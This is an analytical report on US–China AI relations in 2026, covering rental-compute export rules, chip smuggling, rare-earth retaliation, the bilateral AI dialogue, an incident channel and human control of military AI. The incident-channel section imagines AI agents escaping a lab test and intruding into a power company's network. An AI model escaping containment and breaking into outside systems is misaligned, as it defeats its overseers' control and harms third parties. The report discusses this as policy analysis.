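However, companies can hide who uses the chips. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting chips to China. The same intermediary can therefore rent out computing power and smuggle chips, and an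 inspector who finds chips missing from one of its sites may not know which has happened.

### Beijing's reply and the case for self-reliance

Guo Jiakun responded for the foreign ministry on 17 November. According to The Business Times, he accused Washington of abusing export controls, overstretching national security, and interfering in China's normal trade with other countries. He said the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised "necessary measures" without specifying them. Lin's article on the rule's effects, published after 1 December, mentions no Chinese countermeasure, but this is weak evidence that there had been none because the article is about AI models, not trade.

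Washington disputes that the restriction is new and, according to Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, presents the measures as closing loopholes. BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered rentals is therefore useful diplomatically as well as legally, since a government that enforces an old prohibition can deny that it has broken a truce. Chinese companies that had signed leases of five to seven years would be unlikely to agree that the restriction is old.

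Brian Wong, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, expects the curbs to reinforce China's drive to replace American technology. Wong thinks China's priority is to end its reliance on the United States within two or three years, and that the rule has brought the timetable forward without changing the goal. Investors seem to have expected Chinese chipmakers to gain. On 17 November shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9%, while shares in the model developers MiniMax and Zhipu fell more than 6%.

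Wong's argument is weaker because Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will provide less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia ships, ServerNews reports. Huawei was also speeding up development before the rule, having announced that its Ascend 960DT training chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

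The rule even makes some Chinese-designed chips harder to obtain. Many Chinese companies design chips that foreign factories make, and BIS has removed some of the ways those factories could show that an advanced chip was not meant for a data centre and so did not need a licence. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Chip designers that cannot use foreign factories will have to compete with Huawei for China's limited manufacturing capacity.

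The rule could help China more with software. Engineers have little reason to adapt their programs to Huawei's chips while they can rent Nvidia's, and most leading developers have not done so. Of 22 notable models Chinese companies had developed by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei, and Kyle Chan told VOA that such companies will have a head start. Chan also expects the gap with the best American models to widen before China becomes less vulnerable.

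### What the rule costs model developers

If the rule stopped all overseas rental and nothing replaced it, China would lose about 1 million of its current 4.6 million H100-equivalents. On IFP's forecast, it would have 6 million at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. Companies that train large models would bear most of the loss.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10% of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's computing power for frontier training by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the title of ChinaTalk's article would therefore require stopping roughly half of the rented supply. A delay in computing power need not delay the abilities of Chinese models by the same amount, because Chinese companies can still learn from American models through distillation. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,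 Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives one estimate that the gap is already six and a half months.

The rule threatens some developers more than others. Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while other companies train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was already late, and one source told Reuters that the rule could push it into 2027. American companies have also contributed to delays by blocking attempts to distil their models. Chan thinks that blocking distillation will affect updates to existing models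 sooner, while the limits on computing power will do more harm to the large training runs behind new ones.

The rule's effects depend on enforcement. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, but the Commerce Department has to apply the rule, and other departments accuse Commerce of delaying action against Megaspeed. Chinese developers might also respond in ways Washington would like even less. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that they will try harder to steal model weights, which would spare them the most expensive part of developing a model.

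### Minerals as a counter-lever

Beijing's best means of pressure is its control of certain minerals. Gallium and germanium are used in specialised semiconductors and optical equipment, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. Some of the 17 metals known as rare earths are used in magnets that stay strong at high temperatures. Cars, missiles and chipmaking machines contain these magnets. The magnets cost little compared with the finished product, but a factory that runs out of them may have to stop production.

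Chinese officials have used these materials in answer to American measures, and both governments have at times relaxed their controls together.

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightens controls on chipmaking and high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and blocks the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
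| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Had begun to approve more magnet exports |
| September and October 2025 | Extends export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Extends rare-earth controls to goods made abroad |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on affiliates | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power | Promises "necessary measures" |

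The clearest example of this pattern came in December 2024, when China banned exports of the three minerals to the United States. Holland & Knight (2024) described the ban as retaliation for the new chip rules. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the decision on the H20 was part of a deal on magnets, though MOFCOM denied having asked for the chip.

The rules MOFCOM announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. Foreign companies would have needed its permission to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company selling magnets made with Chinese dysprosium to a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines would have had to apply to Beijing. MOFCOM said it would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users. It would decide case by case on applications connected with AI that had potential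 military uses or with advanced chips, meaning logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and memory chips with at least 256 layers.

MOFCOM's rule resembled the American controls that the ministry condemned. It claimed authority over trade between two foreign countries because the goods contained a Chinese material, as Washington does when foreign factories use American technology. This similarity weakens Guo's complaint about American interference in China's trade with other countries. Naming advanced chips and military AI in a rule about metals let Beijing threaten the industries in which China itself was most vulnerable, while allowing exports to ordinary car and appliance makers.

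Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. MOFCOM then suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and the ban on the three minerals until 27 November 2026. BIS (2025) suspended its rule on affiliates until 9 November 2026. Beijing kept the licensing system of April 2025, so it could still slow shipments without announcing anything. American officials complained repeatedly that magnets were arriving too slowly and raised the matter with Vice Premier He Lifeng again in early November 2026.

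The truce rested on what The Business Times calls a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. On 17 November, a week after the October rules were due to return, the newspaper described the truce as fragile but still in place. It identified the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony as Beijing's next opportunity, because the ban would return on 27 November if officials let its suspension lapse. Wong expected targeted measures like this but did not think Beijing would abandon the truce, because Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen, where the two governments also planned to discuss AI safety.

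The threat of a mineral shortage won Beijing at most a year of American restraint. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributes the November rule to the scandal around Jensen Huang, which had put the Commerce Department under pressure to act. If so, the threat mattered less to the administration than the risk of looking weak on smuggling. The threat will also weaken if Beijing uses it often, because American companies will find other suppliers for the same reason that Chinese companies are turning to Huawei.

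## Talks with the United States and human control of weapons

Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington restricted the renting of American chips abroad, and the two discussed keeping AI under human control. Their governments have been able to discuss AI safety during the dispute over chips partly because they treat the subjects separately. China has agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks, to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. American officials say Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in military decisions, but Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this.

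### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, not its arms control department. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because generalist diplomats ran the talks and neither side gave a leading role to an institution that understood frontier models and had authority over them. The change of president is a simpler explanation, since the American delegation came from the outgoing White House and an envoy's office that also disappeared. Technical agencies might still have kept up some lower-level contact if they had led the talks.

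In Lima in November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In mid-2026 Asia Society still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

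The promise committed Beijing to little, because the statement set no limit on China's nuclear warheads and required no inspections. The Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. China had long resisted nuclear arms talks, and official discussions had stalled before the Lima meeting.

The statement also covers only the last step of a nuclear decision. Suppose satellites detect what may be a missile launch. Software classifies the signal, a second program estimates where the missile will land, and a third ranks the possible responses, all before a leader sees anything. The leader then decides, as the statement requires, but relies on what the three programs have selected. Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly writes that the problem goes beyond "controlling the button", because militaries are embedding AI at many points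 in systems that people and machines operate together. Qi's essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's security centre.

Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide these systems into steps, identify the risks at each one and look for red lines that both can accept. They could also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. The centre does research for the foreign ministry, so its proposals probably reach officials, but they are not Chinese policy.

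### From the Beijing summit to the trade talks

Trump and Xi revived the official dialogue on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Five days later, Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave it a much broader purpose, to serve human civilisation and the well-being of all countries (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). China listed the dialogue among the summit's formal results, but the United States had still issued no matching statement when Asia Society published its analysis weeks later.

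Some former American officials wanted the talks whatever they produced. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued that they would show Washington where Chinese AI was going, what its weaknesses were and even how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good reason for Washington to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little, especially about a model that has behaved dangerously.

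The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Judging by Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), MOFCOM mentioned the session in one sentence of a briefing mostly about tariffs, a trade council and an investment council. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two teams discussed risks and public benefits and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents.

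Asia Society had predicted that each government's choice of host ministry would show how it saw the problem. In 2024 both treated AI as a matter for diplomacy, but in 2026 it became part of an economic negotiation. The trade channel is useful because it meets often and its leaders, He Lifeng and Bessent, report to people who can make decisions. But neither man controls his country's military or the bodies that test models, and either government could cancel a meeting about software escaping human control over a tariff dispute.

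Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Two days later, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The next round was scheduled for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

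The White House called the same body the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use this term instead of "AI", but the Chinese foreign ministry kept using "AI" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The difference is mostly in wording, though a reader of the American text could think the two governments were discussing only machines smarter than people.

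China and the United States also differ over the role of the dialogue. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

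### What the incident channel is for

Neither government has published a definition of an AI "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. He also asked who would answer at each end of the channel. The channel is useful only if the person who receives a message can find out what happened.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the obvious model for such an incident. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped a test and entered the computers of an American power company, American investigators would see an attack from Chinese addresses. The Chinese government might know that it was an accident, or might know nothing yet. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack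 was under way.

Qi Haotian has the most practical design for the channel. He would limit it to establishing whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. Each side would fill in a short template, which for the power company might look like this:

- **Time window:** between 02:10 and 03:40 Beijing time.
- **Sector affected:** electricity, one company's office network.
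- **Confidence about the cause:** moderate that an escaped test agent was responsible.
- **Signs of faking:** none found so far.
- **Containment:** the laboratory has shut down the test cluster and withdrawn the agents' passwords.

A message like this would let the American side compare its own logs with the reported times and decide whether to treat the intrusion as an emergency or an attack. It would also reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of its agents, which Beijing would hesitate to tell a government that wants to know its weaknesses. The sender could also be lying, since a state that had ordered the attack would have reason to call it an accident.

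The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow faced the same objection and was still useful. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre notes that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and used it in the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. It gave leaders a few more hours before they had to act, though it settled none of their disputes. Dong wants a similar pause when a fake video causes a crisis, because experts may need days to expose a video that anyone can make in minutes.

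The AI channel grew out of the trade talks, but the incidents most likely to start a war would involve the two countries' armed forces, which talk to each other separately. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and another, on unsafe encounters at sea, met in Shanghai later that month. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, though progress has been slow. If a Chinese drone's software failed near Taiwan, an official in the trade channel would have to get the facts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

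### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

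The presidents met on 19 November. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua also reported that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The table compares what each side has put on record since 2024.

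| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | The same, in a written statement |
| New dialogue, May 2026 | Formal result of the summit | Bessent's "protocol", described on television |
| Regular dialogue, September 2026 | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, next round in November | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November |
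| Incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release, November 2026 | Not in Xinhua's summit account | Bessent expects an exchange of methods |
| Human control, November 2026 | AI in general "always under human control" | Humans involved in military decisions |
| Rules, November 2026 | Xi names none | Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" |

Bessent gave two very different descriptions of the military agreement. Requiring a human in "any military decisions" would cover each choice of target, while requiring that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human would cover only the order to begin. A commander who sends out a thousand drones and lets their software choose what to hit would meet the second condition but not the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has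 explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

Bessent probably described a general exchange about human control as a military agreement, though Xi may have agreed to something specific and preferred not to publish it, perhaps to avoid binding the PLA. Trump told NBC on the day of the meeting that both leaders thought some minimum limits would be good, but that they had not discussed definitions, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. Beijing also had little reason to hide such a principle, because it had already said publicly that weapons should stay under human control. The leaders could have put a written commitment in the joint statement that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued on the same trip, which covered nuclear risk reduction.

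Trump later described his own understanding as "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that would not destroy "trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Xi's published remarks do not contradict this, but they do not commit China to any particular regulation.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

The second round of the AI dialogue was planned as a separate meeting of officials. Two days after the Shenzhen summit, United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade channel. In a 24 November column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. According to the column's photo caption, the dialogue was still due that month.

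There is no good evidence that the dialogue then took place, and neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. This is surprising because MOFCOM usually reports such meetings promptly. For example, a working group on agriculture, set up under the same trade arrangements, met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry described its "frank, deep and constructive" exchanges the next day (Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*). Officials may have postponed the AI session or held it quietly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could announce the session's results or a new date for it.

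### What Chinese strategists want from military AI, and what they fear

Chinese military planners regard AI as a decisive advantage, and Chen Yixin drew the same conclusion from the Iran conflict. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics, as part of making the PLA a world-class force by mid-century. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its opponents.

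Qi agrees about the advantages but gives an unusually full account of the dangers, which he groups by the scale of the fighting. He is a civilian academic, so his essay is better evidence of what Chinese officials can read than of what military officers believe.

In a single engagement, AI helps soldiers find a target and fire sooner. Mistakes here usually stay small, though they can spread. Across a whole theatre of war, such as the seas around Taiwan, AI combines reports from many sources and recommends actions to commanders. Qi fears that the battle may then move too fast for them to control, or that the system may "seduce" them into following its advice, so that a local incident grows into a war. He also warns that an opaque model trained on unreliable data can lead its users to misjudge what the other side is doing.

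Liao makes a similar argument about commanders under pressure. If a program proposes 120 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer has 30 seconds per target. That is too little time to check the evidence, so the officer will probably approve nearly everything. A human is involved in every decision, as Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement requires, but the program makes most of them. An agreement that dealt with this would have to cover the officer's time, information and freedom to refuse.

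Qi thinks the greatest danger is to nuclear deterrence. A country deters an attack if enough of its missiles would survive to strike back. AI could help the stronger side find hidden missile launchers and submarines, which might tempt it to try to destroy them all at once. Fearing this, the weaker side might fire early to avoid losing its weapons. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more reason to worry. Qi's remedies include mutual promises not to use nuclear weapons first. China already has such a policy and has urged other nuclear powers to adopt it, so the proposal would require more change from the United States than from China.

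Qi doubts that either military will hold back on its own. In an ordinary security dilemma, each side arms only because it fears the other. Qi thinks this rivalry is worse because both sides also want to use the technology to change the balance in their favour. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security", but in the same essay he argues that a shared fear of losing control gives them reason to cooperate. The weak point in this argument is that military planners can accept all these dangers and still decide that a slower system would lose the war.

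### The arms control white paper and autonomous weapons

China's government stated its official position in an arms control white paper on 27 November 2025. The paper calls for human control of weapon systems, military AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and mechanisms for quality control and risk response. According to AI Safety in China, it also repeats China's promise to avoid an AI arms race. The white paper has no legal force and sets no test that foreign governments could use to check whether a Chinese weapon complies.

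The government was more selective about weapons of mass destruction. It described the risks of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". This appears to be the first time a central government policy document has singled out that danger. The document's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention AI, though TC260 had already covered the nuclear and biological dangers in its Framework. China had recently hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, so the government may have emphasised chemicals mostly to advertise that work.

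The white paper calls for governments to write global rules by consensus, which would let any major military power block them. China also wants the United Nations to host the negotiations. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China described the weapons it was concerned about as lethal, operating without human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An armed drone that chooses its own targets but has a working off switch falls outside this very narrow category, so China could support a ban on that category and still build most of the autonomous weapons that armies want.

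A Pentagon directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Qi calls China's approach similar in spirit but "more explicitly regulatory". That is hard to accept because the Chinese texts he cites are diplomatic statements about what all countries should do, while the American directive sets rules for the US military's own weapons. However, the Pentagon wrote the directive and can change it, and in September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

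The Netherlands has backed Beijing's preferred route. In late November 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement supporting multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to a South China Morning Post story relayed by the Egyptian site El Balad. The statement also promised continued dialogue on export controls, which cover the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

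### Negotiators without matching institutions

Even a clear agreement between the two presidents would need officials who could carry it out. The "expertise-authority gap" that Asia Society finds in Beijing also exists in Washington. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release and depends on voluntary arrangements with companies. It is also vulnerable to political pressure. The White House removed one director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

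CAISI's natural counterpart in China would be CnAISDA, but that network does not test models. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would make its presence in official talks awkward. According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers so far. Asia Society will treat the inclusion of Zeng Yi as a sign of how Beijing intends to approach the talks, since he has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

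The two governments could start with a technical subject, the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Asia Society thinks this may be the easiest early topic because neither country wants these abilities to reach anyone else. The US Department of Energy and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone make nuclear or radiological weapons. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and Chen Yixin presents American models as a threat to China's networks. The white paper suggests that Beijing would be most comfortable starting with chemicals.

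Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several layers of contact rather than a single treaty. Kyle Chan similarly thinks a "grand bargain" is very unlikely for now. The most useful early result might be a list of who in each country can test a model and who can order a laboratory to stop.

### Why chips stay in a separate conversation

The dialogue officially covers AI's risks and benefits, and both governments handle chips separately. Sun Chenghao said in May that separate meetings on chips might create a better atmosphere. Both sides kept the issues apart in November despite a serious dispute over the American rule on rented computing power. On 17 November Guo condemned the rule as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", Global Times reported. Two days later Xi discussed AI safety with Trump, and Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions neither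 chips nor the rule. On the American side, Bessent also separated the issues, telling CNBC that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition".

Keeping safety talks separate from export controls helps the two governments agree on measures that benefit both, whichever is ahead. China does not need more Nvidia chips to report an escaped AI agent or to keep humans in control of its missiles. The Lima statement would probably not exist if every such measure had to wait for a deal on export controls. The separation also prevents either government from using safety as leverage, at least in the meetings on safety.

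But the AI dialogue and the trade talks are hard to keep separate because He Lifeng and Bessent lead both. Each knows what the other wants on chips when they discuss safety. Chinese officials could also raise export controls as one of TC260's "inherent" risks of AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that neither government's account of the May summit mentioned the competition over technology, which CSIS considers essential to understanding what both sides were doing.

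The arrangement also leaves out the measures that would constrain frontier AI most. Beijing rejected Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown partly because it came with tighter chip controls. Any future limit on training would raise the same issue, since a country with fewer chips would want to know whether the limit would lock in its disadvantage. The dialogue cannot settle that question because computing power is outside its scope.

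Bessent hoped to discuss testing models before release, which belongs partly to each of the two agendas. Officials can compare test methods without mentioning chips, but Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system itself. In Washington, this can sound like a request for the technology that export controls are meant to withhold.
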